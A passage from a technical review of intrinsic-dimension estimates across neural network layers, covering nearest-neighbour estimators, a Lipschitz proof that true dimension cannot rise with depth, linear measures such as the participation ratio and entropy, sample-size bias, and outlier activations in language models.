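However, a fourfold range of k covers only a narrow range of distances. In 20 dimensions, quadrupling k increases the distance to the kth neighbour by only 7%. By the formula for thickened clouds, a ten-dimensional cloud with an estimate of 40 at k = 32 would give about 44 at k = 16 and 36 at k = 64. On a plot of the whole profile, that change could be mistaken for stability. The sweep by Schulte and Rügamer is a stronger test because its highest neighbour rank is 32 times its lowest. Over that range, the estimate for a thickened ten-dimensional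 cloud would fall from 40 to 25. But they used the sweep to show that the estimates rise with depth, and did not look for a plateau across ranks at each layer.

Cheng and colleagues used the same k at every layer of a given model and collection, so each neighbourhood held the same share of the data, but its radius relative to the whole cloud grew with dimension. In an evenly filled ball, a neighbourhood around the centre with 32 of 10,000 points reaches 56% of the way to the edge in ten dimensions and 87% in 40. They therefore measured the peak at a coarser relative scale than the rest of the profile. Since edges lower the estimate more at coarser scales, this choice probably flattened the peak and is unlikely to have created it.

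The choice of k is a bigger problem when they compare ordinary text with text whose words are shuffled. They selected k separately for the shuffled text, and in 12 of the 15 combinations it differed from the value for ordinary text, sometimes by a factor of four. Some of the difference between the two profiles could therefore come from the difference in neighbourhood scale.

### When the scale changes a comparison

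A profile compares the dimensions of several point clouds, so the main question is whether the scale changes their order. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison between vision models instead of layers. It estimates the dimension of each model's representations of natural photographs, using MLE with 100 neighbours. Models with lower dimension classified images more accurately. Their representations were also more similar to those of the most accurate model, and better at predicting brain activity in people who viewed the same photographs.

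As Yu and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, the estimates fell and all three correlations weakened. A uniform fall would have left the correlations unchanged, so some models' estimates must have fallen more than others. The same could happen across the layers of a single network, and a large enough difference would move or remove the peak.

They also separated scale from sample size by holding the sample at 1,000 photographs. When these were the nearest neighbours of one randomly chosen photograph, the correlations stayed significant across a range of neighbourhood sizes. When they were drawn at random from the whole collection, and so lay much farther apart, the correlations were weaker and depended on the neighbourhood size. Since the sample size was the same, the difference came from the distance between the photographs.

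This is hard to reconcile with the results of Ansuini and colleagues, who also drew their images at random from a large collection but found a strong correlation between dimension and error across 14 classifiers. TwoNN uses the smallest possible neighbourhoods, which may partly compensate for the sparse sample, but the two studies also differ in their models and images.

Yu and colleagues used their earlier results to choose the number of neighbours for a later analysis of four model families. They used 50 for accuracy and similarity between models, and 1,000 for brain activity. Using 1,000 fits poorly with their conclusion that local dimension is the better predictor. Choosing the scale after seeing which one works best also tends to make correlations look stronger than they are. Choosing the number of neighbours by eye for a layer profile carries a similar risk, unless the researcher fixes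 the selection rule before looking at the curve.

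## The proof that true dimension cannot rise with depth

Schulte and Rügamer (AISTATS 2026) define the true dimension in the limit where the distance between points shrinks to zero. They prove that ordinary layers cannot raise it, and conclude that the rising estimates do not track it, even approximately. The proof is sound, but it covers fewer of the published profiles than they suggest, and it does little to explain what the rise reflects.

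### Dimension at a vanishing radius

Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly chosen input has its representation within distance r of a point x. Like volume, this probability shrinks in proportion to rᵈ in d dimensions. The pointwise dimension at x is the exponent in the limit of tiny radii:

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r → 0

For points spread evenly over a square with sides of length one, the probability is πr² away from the edges. The fraction is 1.75 at a radius of 0.01 and 1.92 at a radius of one millionth. The factor π keeps it below 2, but it slowly approaches 2 as the radius shrinks to zero.

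Nearest-neighbour estimators do not have that problem because they compare two distances, so constant factors cancel. If the sample could grow without limit, neighbours would become arbitrarily close, and TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE would converge to the pointwise dimension. Schulte and Rügamer therefore treat the pointwise dimension as what these estimators are meant to measure. They prove the same results for the Hausdorff dimension, an older definition based on covering a set with ever smaller pieces.

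### Why a Lipschitz map cannot raise it

Let L be the largest factor by which a Lipschitz map f stretches any distance. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Take a small ball of radius r around x. If the dimension at x is d, the ball has a probability of about C·rᵈ, where C is a constant.
2. Every point in the ball ends up within L·r of f(x).
3. The ball of radius R = L·r around f(x) therefore has a probability of at least C·rᵈ, which equals (C/Lᵈ)·Rᵈ.
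4. If the output had a higher dimension e, this probability would be proportional to Rᵉ. That is smaller than any fixed multiple of Rᵈ once R is small enough, which contradicts step 3.

Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the true dimension can only stay level or fall with depth.

Continuity alone would not be enough for the proof, because a continuous map can raise dimension. A space-filling curve, for example, maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square, raising the dimension from one to two. It can do this because it stretches distances by factors that grow without limit as the distances shrink.

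The result also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, such as one for each image category, because the argument concerns only the region around a single point. Mixing categories could not explain the rising estimates, because the estimates also rose when Schulte and Rügamer measured each category separately, in ResNet-34 and in other image classifiers.

A Lipschitz map whose inverse is also Lipschitz preserves dimension. Many layers have no such inverse, so the true dimension may fall. But the theorem gives no reason to think that it falls where the estimates do, so the fall in the published profile is no better established as a change in true dimension than the rise.

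### Which layers are Lipschitz

Linear and convolutional layers are Lipschitz, and so are pooling, softmax, residual additions (which add a layer's input to its output) and the usual activation functions. Normalization layers divide by a measure of the size of the activations, but they are Lipschitz too because implementations add a small constant that keeps the divisor from being zero. A chain of Lipschitz layers is also Lipschitz, with a factor no larger than the product of the separate factors. Fifty layers that each double some distances could together stretch a distance by about 10¹⁵. The theorem still holds, but the limit could be a good approximation only at radii far smaller than the distance between any two points in a real sample.

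Self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different tokens, is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs. It weights the tokens according to products of their representations, so no single stretching factor holds for arbitrarily large inputs. This exception seems harmless, because many transformers normalize the representations just before attention, which bounds them, and because the proof needs a stretching factor only in a small region around each point.

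Schulte and Rügamer list some operations that are not Lipschitz, such as rounding activations to a few allowed values and top-k gating, which sends each token to a few of a model's many subnetworks. These can't raise the dimension either. Rounding leaves finitely many possible outputs, so the dimension is zero. Gating chooses among a finite number of maps, and if each is Lipschitz, the output consists of finitely many pieces, none with a higher dimension than the input.

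The conflict with published measurements is clearest for ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it cannot raise the true dimension. Yet Recanatesi and colleagues report that ReLU steps raised the estimated dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19 across their networks and image categories. They describe the increase as consistent, but the range includes 1, which would mean no change, and they did not publish the data behind it. They found that the later compression came mainly from the weight matrices applied before ReLU.

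### Why the theorem does not cover single tokens

The theorem assumes that the point cloud at one layer determines the cloud at the next. This is true of the image classifiers that Ansuini and colleagues studied, because they recorded all the activations at each chosen layer. Studies of transformers often keep only one token per input, such as the last token of a prompt. Attention also uses the other tokens to compute that token's next representation, so its current representation alone doesn't determine the next one. Two prompts can have the same last-token representation at one layer and different ones at the next.

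Vision transformers give a simple counterexample. Many add a "class token" to the pieces of the image to collect the information needed for classification. This token starts as the same vector for every image, so its point cloud is a single point with dimension zero. After the first attention layer, the token differs from image to image, so if images vary continuously, the cloud's true dimension has risen.

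In their own measurements, Schulte and Rügamer used a single token from each network: the class token for vision transformers, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the last token for language models. The theorem applies only to all the tokens taken together. For a single token, it implies only that the dimension can never exceed that of the whole input, so the dimension can rise from one layer to the next within that limit. Schulte and Rügamer describe the rising curves in language models as a violation of the theorem, but a rise within that limit is consistent with it.

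### Text has dimension zero

Schulte and Rügamer have a separate argument for language models, which does cover single tokens. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable, meaning they could all be put in one endless list. Each position in a prompt gives exactly one representation at each layer, so the possible representations are countable too. Suppose one of them, x, has probability p > 0. A ball of any radius r around x has probability at least p, so log μ(B(x, r)) stays bounded as log r goes to minus infinity, and their ratio tends to zero.

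The true dimension of a deterministic language model's representations is therefore zero at every layer, whether or not the model is Lipschitz. This makes every positive estimate wrong, so the objection applies equally to rising, falling and flat curves.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this result to images. They argue that one can imagine a smooth transition between two images but not between two words, and that pixels are only a technical approximation to continuous light. The distinction is reasonable, but the image files a network receives are as discrete as text. An image with 150,528 color values, each with 256 possible levels, is one of finitely many, so images also have dimension zero if the limit is taken literally.

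For text, the limit has little to do with what a sample can measure. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even a tiny fraction of them would be too many to distinguish from a continuous cloud using a sample of 10,000. A dimension estimate of 20 from such a sample describes how the number of neighbours grows with distance at the scale of the gaps between sampled points, so the lemma does not contradict it.

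### A hump with no change in dimension

The dimension estimated from a finite sample can differ from the true dimension. For example, if 1,000 random points lie in a rectangle 10,000 units long and one unit wide, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about five units away, several times the rectangle's width. The points therefore look like points on a line, and TwoNN should give about 1.1, although the rectangle is two-dimensional.

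Now let a layer divide the long coordinate by 10,000. This never increases a distance, so it is a Lipschitz map. The result is a square in which the nearest neighbour is typically 0.016 units away, and TwoNN should give about two. A further layer that divides the other coordinate by 10,000 makes the cloud look like a line again:

| Shape of the cloud | Typical distance to nearest neighbour | Estimated dimension | True dimension |
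| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 by 1 | 5 | about 1.1 | 2 |
| 1 by 1 | 0.016 | about 2 | 2 |
| 1 by 0.0001 | 0.0005 | about 1.1 | 2 |

These two Lipschitz layers make the estimated dimension rise and fall while the true dimension stays at two. The estimator is working correctly, because a strip much narrower than the gaps between its points is close to a line at that scale. With about a million points in the original rectangle, the nearest neighbour would typically be 0.05 units away, and the estimate would be close to two from the start.

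In this example, the data already had the width, and the first layer only made it noticeable. Layers can also raise the estimate by folding data that has no such hidden direction. For example, suppose the data are points on a line between 0 and 1, and a layer applies a function that climbs from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and returns to 0 over the second half. Two ReLU units can compute this function. Applying it eight times, one layer at a time, gives a zigzag that crosses the full height 256 times. If the network also keeps each point's original position as a second coordinate, the line becomes a curve that fills a square with nearly vertical strokes 0.004 apart. In a sample of 1,000 points, the typical distance between neighbours is 0.016, much larger than the gap between strokes, so TwoNN should give about two. The curve is still one-dimensional, and with a million points the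 estimate would be close to one.

A rising estimate may mean that the network has evened out a lopsided cloud of points, or that it has folded the cloud into a more complicated shape. Both explanations are consistent with the theorem. Folding would fit Recanatesi and colleagues' view that early layers generate new features.

Schulte and Rügamer call the estimates "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. This is fair if "true" means the limit, but the estimates can still be informative about the cloud at the distances they compare. Schulte and Rügamer also propose a minimum requirement for future estimators, which is that estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They call this requirement necessary but not sufficient, and an estimator that always returned the same number would meet it. A more serious problem is that an estimator could fail the requirement by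 giving the most sensible estimates possible from 1,000 points, about one for the long rectangle and about two for the square.

The idea is still useful because researchers who know how a transformation changes the true dimension can check whether an estimator gets the change right, even when they don't know the dimension itself. In *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Tempczyk (2026) uses transformations of this kind, along with artificial data and harder versions of popular datasets. Leading methods failed some of these tests, and accuracy on simple manifolds did not carry over to other kinds of data.

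### Brightness and contrast in real images

Ansuini and colleagues' brightness experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is close to a real version of the rectangle. For each image, they drew a random number between 0 and 100 and added it to every pixel.

Adding the same brightness to every pixel of an image moves it along one direction in pixel space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so adding up to 100 to each can move it by up to 100 × √784 = 2,800 units. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two original images can be more than √784 = 28 units apart, so the cloud of images becomes about a hundred times as long as it is wide. This lowered its estimated dimension from about 13 to about 3. The estimate probably stayed above one because Ansuini and colleagues used samples of 1,800 images, which puts neighbouring brightness levels less than two units apart, close enough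 for differences between the digits to affect the estimate.

The network trained on the altered images showed the hump that was missing with the original images, and still classified about 98% of new digits correctly. A convolutional layer can easily remove the added brightness, because a filter whose weights sum to zero gives the same output when the same number is added to every pixel it covers. Removing the brightness completely would leave the true dimension the same or reduce it by one, so the estimate could rise while the true dimension falls.

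This is good evidence that a stretched input can cause an early rise. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks for the two image sets were trained with different settings and for different lengths of time. It also doesn't show how much of the rise in large classifiers has the same cause. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that natural photographs contain similar irrelevant variation in brightness and contrast, and that early layers remove it by something like whitening, which rescales a cloud of points so that it varies equally in all directions.

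Huang and colleagues found a similar rise in estimated dimension in real photographs, without a network. They took ImageNet pictures of koalas, subtracted each picture's mean pixel value and divided the result by the standard deviation of its pixels. This removes differences in overall brightness and contrast, so it should lower the true dimension slightly or leave it unchanged. Yet the estimates rose from 24.9 to 72.2 with one version of their method and from 45.0 to 70.0 with the other. The second increase is more informative, because Huang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two versions on the raw pictures to a poor match with the simulated points used for calibration. A first layer that only standardized the images in this way could produce a substantial early rise in the estimates.

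Doimo describes something similar in ResNet-152, where the early layers destroy input patterns that are not useful for classification. The estimated dimension peaks around the layer where those patterns are gone. This fits the account based on brightness and contrast, but other changes in the same layers could also contribute.

### A synthetic task with no early rise

If irrelevant variation causes the rise, data without it should show no rise. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) reports such a case. It introduces the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks. In these tasks, each category generates a few high-level features, each of these generates several lower-level features, and so on down to the input. This is loosely how a picture of a person contains a face, which contains eyes and a mouth, which consist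 of edges. Several combinations of lower-level features can stand for the same higher-level one, and a network has to learn which are equivalent.

In an appendix, Cagnetta and colleagues call a rise in intrinsic dimension near the input counter-intuitive and say it is impossible for smooth manifolds. They give the kind of explanation that Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, which appeared three years later, requires. Multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor makes the manifold look one-dimensional, and a network that shrinks this coordinate again will seem to raise the dimension.

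They then measured a convolutional network trained on one of their tasks, which has just over 6,000 possible inputs. They estimated dimension from how the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the number of points P grows, instead of comparing each point's first two neighbours. In d dimensions, this distance shrinks in proportion to P^(−1/d), so ten times as many points reduce it by 90% in one dimension but only by 21% in ten. The estimate fell steadily from the input to the output, with no early rise. They attribute this to their data having no spurious or noisy directions.

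The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such a direction and checking whether a hump appeared. They also used a different kind of estimator from the studies that found humps, and tested only one network on one small task. The inputs are sequences of symbols, so their true dimension is zero, and the steady fall depends on the finite scale of measurement as much as any published rise does. Ansuini and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from MNIST, where they produced a hump by adding the irrelevant variation themselves.

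### Why the neighbours move apart

Stretched images cannot explain the rise in language models, which don't receive pixels. Schulte and Rügamer trace that rise to neighbours moving apart in the early layers, and they considered three possible reasons for it:

- **Ambient dimension.** Points tend to be farther apart in spaces with more dimensions, but every hidden layer in these models has a width of 4,096.
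- **Angles.** The representations could be turning away from each other. The average cosine similarity, which is one for vectors that point the same way and zero for perpendicular ones, hardly changes with depth. It stays around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia.
- **Length.** The representations get longer from layer to layer, and their average length follows almost the same curve as the neighbour distances.

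They consider length the most likely. Their intuitive explanation is that a model must add each prompt's specific context to its last token to predict the next one, and does so by moving the tokens into different regions of the space.

Growing length may well explain the distances, but uniform growth leaves the estimates unchanged, so the growth must be uneven in some way. The average cosine similarity is a poor test of whether that unevenness is in the angles. The estimators depend on close neighbours, and with 10,000 prompts, a prompt's two nearest neighbours are only 0.02% of the prompts it could pair with. The angles between close neighbours could therefore change a lot without visibly affecting the average over all pairs.

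Image classifiers give another reason to doubt that length is the general cause. In the four convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer measured, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers even though the representations tend to get shorter with depth, which they say is expected because most later layers are narrower. Vision transformers are more like language models, in that their representations generally get longer. An explanation for all these networks has to involve the shape of the cloud as well as its size.

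Their idea about context suggests one way the shape could change. Each transformer layer adds an update to the representation. If the updates for different prompts point in nearly unrelated directions, they add a similar amount to every squared distance, as a slight thickening of the cloud would. Updates that doubled the squared distance between neighbours would also roughly double the estimated dimension, according to the approximation for thickened clouds. Testing this would require measuring the updates separately for near and distant pairs of prompts.

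The match that Schulte and Rügamer found between matrix entropy and the estimates fits uneven growth, but does not identify the directions responsible.

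## Whether linear measures show the same profile

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the hump reflects how variance is spread over the directions of the space. If so, it should also appear in linear measures, which depend only on the covariance matrix of the point cloud and so avoid the errors that edges, hubs and the neighbourhood scale cause in nearest-neighbour estimates. In trained networks, the linear measures mostly give a profile of similar shape, but their values can differ from the nearest-neighbour estimates by a factor of ten.

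### Three ways to count directions

The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix are the variances of the cloud along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives that direction's share of the variance, p₁, p₂, and so on. Three measures summarize these shares:

- The participation ratio (PR) is (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), which is the same as 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).
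- The PCA count is the smallest number of principal components that together hold a fixed share of the variance, usually 90%.
- Matrix entropy is S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is a logarithm, so the number to compare with the other two is e^S.

If D directions have equal variance and the rest have none, PR and e^S both equal D. Adding one direction with a tiny variance raises the strict count to D + 1 but hardly changes the PR, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. They also note that the logarithm of the PR belongs to the same family of entropies as matrix entropy.

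The three measures can still differ enormously on one cloud:

| Distribution of the variance | PR | PCA count (90%) | e^S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 equal directions | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Half in one direction, half shared equally by 500 others | 4 | 401 | 45 |
| The same cloud without the large direction | 500 | 450 | 500 |

The last two rows show, in exaggerated form, what early layers may do to brightness in photographs. Removing the dominant direction multiplies the PR by 125 and e^S by 11, but raises the PCA count by only an eighth. A study that relies on the PCA count could therefore miss a rise that the PR would show clearly.

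### One dimension in a hundred directions

Linear and nonlinear measures can also disagree because the cloud is curved. Consider a closed curve with 100 coordinates:

x(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t), for t from 0 to 2π

One number, t, is enough to locate any point on the curve, so its true dimension is one. But the 100 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio (PR) is exactly 100.

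The curve is about 1,300 units long, and every point on it is about 7 units from the centre. If we choose 1,000 points at random, consecutive points along the curve are about 1.3 units apart on average, while a random pair is typically 10 units apart. The two nearest neighbours of a point are almost always on the same short stretch of the curve, so TwoNN should estimate a dimension of about one. Both answers are right, because the curve has one degree of freedom but bends through 100 directions.

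Uneven variance instead pushes the linear measure below the nearest-neighbour estimate. Hadfield reports a TwoNN estimate of 1.94 for a flat cloud of 1,000 points, but the cloud's PR is only about 1.15 because most of its variance is in one direction.

Hadfield's derivation helps to explain this gap. It goes as follows:

1. In a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two random points is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, with weights proportional to the variances.
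2. Replace this sum with a scaled chi-squared variable, which is a sum of ν equally weighted squares, and choose ν so that the mean and variance stay the same. This makes ν equal to the PR.
3. The second neighbour of a point is then typically 2^(1/ν) times as far away as the first, and from that ratio TwoNN would give a dimension of ν.

(The quantity that Hadfield goes on to define has singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, where this derivation calls for variances. That is why it comes to 1.51 for the flat cloud and not 1.15.)

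Step 2 is accurate for typical distances, but nearest-neighbour distances are the shortest in the sample. Two points can be very close only if they nearly coincide in every direction, including those with little variance. As the sample grows and neighbours get closer, these low-variance directions matter more. The TwoNN estimate for a Gaussian cloud should therefore rise with sample size, towards the number of directions with nonzero variance.

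### The gap in VGG-16

Ansuini and colleagues ran PCA on every network and layer in their 2019 study. The eigenvalues declined smoothly, with no gap between important directions and negligible ones, so they used the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance as an ad hoc measure. This number was about one or two orders of magnitude higher than the TwoNN estimate. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the PCA count was about 200 and the TwoNN estimate about 18.

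Their comparison with artificial Gaussian points shows that this gap is not just a bias in TwoNN. The artificial points had the same covariance as the real ones, and therefore the same PR, PCA count and entropy, but their TwoNN estimate was far higher. The spread of variance alone therefore cannot explain the low estimate at this layer.

The size of the difference is less certain. Ansuini and colleagues describe the estimate for the artificial data as two orders of magnitude higher, which would put it near 2,000. But their plot's axis is marked only at 10 and 100, and a Gaussian cloud with 90% of its variance in 200 directions should give an estimate of a few hundred at most. The difference seems more likely to be a factor of five to ten.

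They conclude that the representations lie on a strongly curved manifold. Clusters could also contribute. If the photographs of each category form a separate group, the covariance includes the directions that separate the groups, while TwoNN mostly measures the directions within them. Doimo found such groups near the end of ResNet-152. However, the real estimate is stable across sample sizes. This is some evidence against the cluster explanation, because in small samples a photograph's nearest neighbours would more often come from other categories.

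The PCA count also changed across layers in much the same way in VGG-16 with random weights as in the trained network. The TwoNN estimate did not rise and fall in the untrained network. Ansuini and colleagues take this to mean that linear measures don't capture how training changes the representations.

This second result is weaker evidence than the Gaussian comparison, for two reasons. First, the paper attributes the early rise to the loss of a dominant direction, and the PCA count barely changes when that happens. Second, the main profile used 500 photographs per category, which limits each cloud to 499 directions. If the PCA counts come from the same samples, none of them could go much above 450, and this limit could hide real differences between the two networks.

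### The match between entropy and estimated dimension

Schulte and Rügamer compared matrix entropy with estimated dimension in ten trained networks: their three language models, three vision transformers, and AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They first centred the representations so that the entropy would not depend on the point cloud's position. In the language models, the entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much as the GRIDE estimates did. They found a similarly close connection between entropy and estimated dimension in the vision models.

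The match is visual, with no reported correlation coefficient or other measure of how close it is. In the plots for the vision models, each curve has its own vertical axis, so two curves can look alike even if one is much steeper. Entropy is also a logarithm, so a gentle slope can represent a large change in the number of directions. For example, an increase in entropy from 4 to 5 corresponds to an increase from 55 to 148 equal directions. The plots are good evidence that the two measures rise and fall in roughly the same layers, but not that one could be used to predict the other's value.

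Schulte and Rügamer say the small deviations arise because the dimension estimates use only near neighbours, while entropy uses the whole point cloud. Curvature also causes deviations, because it affects the two measures differently.

VGG-16 appears in both studies, and the results may seem to conflict. In the trained network, Schulte and Rügamer found that a linear measure follows the TwoNN curve. Ansuini and colleagues found that a linear measure cannot tell the trained network from an untrained one. Both can be true, and there are two ways to reconcile them:

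- Entropy, like the PCA count, may have much the same profile in the untrained network. The spread of variance would then change with depth while the TwoNN estimate stayed nearly flat, which would be strong evidence against the idea that TwoNN mainly reflects that spread.
- Entropy may be nearly flat in the untrained network, like TwoNN. The disagreement would then come from the PCA count, and Schulte and Rügamer's explanation would survive.

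Measuring entropy in an untrained VGG-16 would decide between them. Schulte and Rügamer used only pretrained networks.

Even a perfect match between the profiles would not show what the layers do. When the long rectangle in the earlier example becomes a square and then a thin strip, the PR goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, as does the TwoNN estimate. The PR also rises from 1 to 2 when a line folds into a dense zigzag. Entropy would behave the same way in both cases, so neither measure can distinguish a network that evens out a lopsided cloud from one that folds it. Taking a larger sample can distinguish them, because it lowers the TwoNN estimate for the zigzag but not for the square.

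### How a small sample flattens the participation ratio

Linear measures avoid the problem of neighbourhood scale, but they still depend on the sample size. For P inputs and Q units, Chun and colleagues show that the PR of the sample is approximately

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

This has the same form as the rule for electrical resistors in parallel, and the smallest of the three quantities has the most influence on the result. The formula assumes that P, Q and the true PR are all large, that the data are centred, and that all inputs have representations of about the same length. (It makes the same assumption about the units.)

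The term 1/P comes from comparing inputs with themselves:

1. Let m be the squared length of each representation, and c the average squared dot product between the representations of two different inputs. If the cloud extends in many directions, two random representations are nearly perpendicular and c is small. The true PR equals m²/c.
2. The standard formula averages the squared dot product over all P² pairs in the sample. P of these pairs consist of an input and itself, and for each of them the squared dot product is m².
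3. The average is therefore about c + m²/P instead of c. Dividing by m² gives 1/PR(true) + 1/P.

The term 1/Q arises in the same way from the units. For a layer with 4,096 units, the formula gives these values:

| Number of inputs | Measured PR when the true PR is 20 | Measured PR when the true PR is 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 48 | 14 | 32 |
| 483 | 19 | 81 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 97 |

With 48 inputs, a peak five times as high as its surroundings appears only 2.3 times as high. But the higher value stays higher, and if the true PR were the same at every layer, the measured PR would be nearly the same too. A small sample can therefore flatten a hump in the PR but cannot create one, if the assumptions hold. The assumption of equal lengths is the most likely to fail in language models, where a few activations can be far larger than the rest.

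The bias can also distort comparisons between studies. A PR of 32 from 48 sentences and a PR of 97 from 10,000 passages could come from the same layer. Entropy and the PCA count have similar upper limits because both depend on the eigenvalues of the sample.

### The corrected estimator and the hump in Llama 3

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out every term in which the same input or the same unit appears twice. Centring the data adds terms, so the full calculation averages over combinations of up to four different inputs and two different units. The resulting estimates of the PR's numerator and denominator are unbiased, but their ratio still has a slight bias, which is usually negligible.

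The correction was tested on artificial data with a true PR of 50 and a little noise. For 200 inputs and 100 units, the formula predicts an uncorrected PR of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across wide ranges of input and unit counts, with a very small bias when either count was very low. Of the estimates compared, it also changed least with sample size in brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans.

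The language model test used a pretrained Llama 3 with 4,096 units per layer and 483 sentences in nine languages. Each sentence was represented by its last token, and the measurements were made separately for each language and then averaged. In the last layer, correcting only for the limited number of sentences worked as well as the full correction, while correcting only for the number of units was no better than no correction. This is expected, because researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

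They then measured all the layers using only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The corrected PR rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The uncorrected values were much too low but followed the same overall profile, although the bias hid finer variations between layers.

This is good evidence that the hump in language models is not peculiar to nearest-neighbour estimators, because hubs, edges and the choice of k do not affect the PR. But it does not show that the true dimension rises, and it comes from one model and a small set of sentences. Most of those sentences presumably end in a full stop. If so, their last tokens would start out almost identical, and the PR could do little but rise.

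Cheng and colleagues' 2024 paper gives GRIDE curves for several language models but no PCA profile to compare them with. They chose GRIDE because PCA assumes a flat subspace and the data may be curved.

### Linear profiles without a hump

Other linear results show a decline with no rise before it. Chun and colleagues cite a 2020 study of object manifolds by Cohen and colleagues, and two later studies, for the observation that dimensionality tends to fall across successive stages of convolutional networks and the visual cortex. (An object manifold is the set of representations that different views or examples of one object produce.) The decline makes it easier to separate categories with a flat boundary. This agrees with the falling part of the hump, but dimensionality could tend to fall overall and still rise briefly first.

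Hadfield measured the singular-value variant of the PR in two language models, and the results conflict more directly with a hump. In BERT, an early 12-layer model, the value fell steadily from about 380 to about 120. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the profile was closer to a valley than a hump: the value dropped from about 1,200 to about 200 in the early layers, stayed there until about layer 20, and then climbed to about 500.

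The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Hadfield drew tokens at random from each model's vocabulary instead of using text, so the cloud extended in most of the available directions from the start. In BERT, the measure came to about 85% of the layer's width for a sample of 10,000 tokens, which left little room for it to rise. Studies that report a hump usually start from the last tokens of real passages, where common words and punctuation marks recur.

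Sample size affects this measure too. With 100 tokens, it came to 11% of the width, close to the maximum that 100 points allow. The layer profile for BERT used 512 tokens, so its starting value of 380 is well below the value of about 650 that 10,000 tokens gave. A larger sample would probably have shown a steeper fall.

These curves show that a trained language model does not produce a hump for every set of inputs, so the architecture and weights alone cannot determine whether one appears. The curves don't refute the hump in ordinary text.

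### Measuring the participation ratio in small neighbourhoods

The PR can also be computed locally. For each data point, Chun and colleagues discard everything beyond a radius r and calculate the corrected PR of what remains, then average the results. On the closed curve with 100 coordinates, this would give about one for a small radius, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight. The correction is essential because a small ball may contain only a few points, and the smallest usable ball contains four.

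On noisy points from a curved artificial manifold, the corrected local PR approached the true dimension as the radius shrank, while the uncorrected version was too low and TwoNN was far too high. On recordings from macaque visual cortex, where the true dimension is unknown, the corrected value was again much lower than the TwoNN estimate.

The resistance to noise depends on having two recordings of the same inputs, so that random variation cancels out. A trained network normally gives identical activations each time it sees the same input, so a second recording would add nothing. But for image classifiers, a researcher could imitate one by changing small details, such as lighting or texture, in a copy of each photograph.

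Chun and colleagues applied only the global version to Llama 3. A layer-by-layer profile of the local version would help separate the explanations for the hump. If thickness from irrelevant detail causes the peak in the nearest-neighbour estimates, the local PR with altered copies should show a much smaller peak. If the peak kept its height, the cloud would have to extend in more directions even within small neighbourhoods, for reasons other than the altered details.

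## Outlier activations, normalization and the choice of tokens

Some linear measurements of language models show a dip instead of a hump. Matrix entropy computed over all the tokens of a single prompt often drops in the middle layers and recovers near the end of the network. Most of this dip seems to come from one token with enormous activations. Nearest-neighbour estimates are much less sensitive to such a token, so the two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions in the same layers of the same model.

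### Where outlier activations occur

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median for its layer. Such activations are very rare. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a middle layer are massive. In one layer, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

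Massive activations always occur in the same few coordinates, and only on certain tokens. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only on the first token of the input. In LLaMA2-7B they also occur on the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral-7B on other punctuation and on words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of these activations to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but fixing them at their averages changed almost nothing, so Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as constants.

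In LLaMA2-7B the massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly the same until layer 30 of 32. They persist because each layer adds its output to its input, so a large value remains until a later layer cancels it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their onset in Qwen3-4B to one layer, whose weights amplify the first token. In other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT, they build up over many layers, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Either way, they are present in the middle layers, where the estimated dimension tends to peak.

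Language models also have "outlier features", which are coordinates with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, using a magnitude threshold of 6. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

### How one large value changes each measure

Suppose a point cloud has a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, so that its participation ratio (PR) is 100. Adding one direction with a variance of 100 gives

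PR = (100 × 1 + 100)² / (100 × 1² + 100²) = 40,000 / 10,100 ≈ 4

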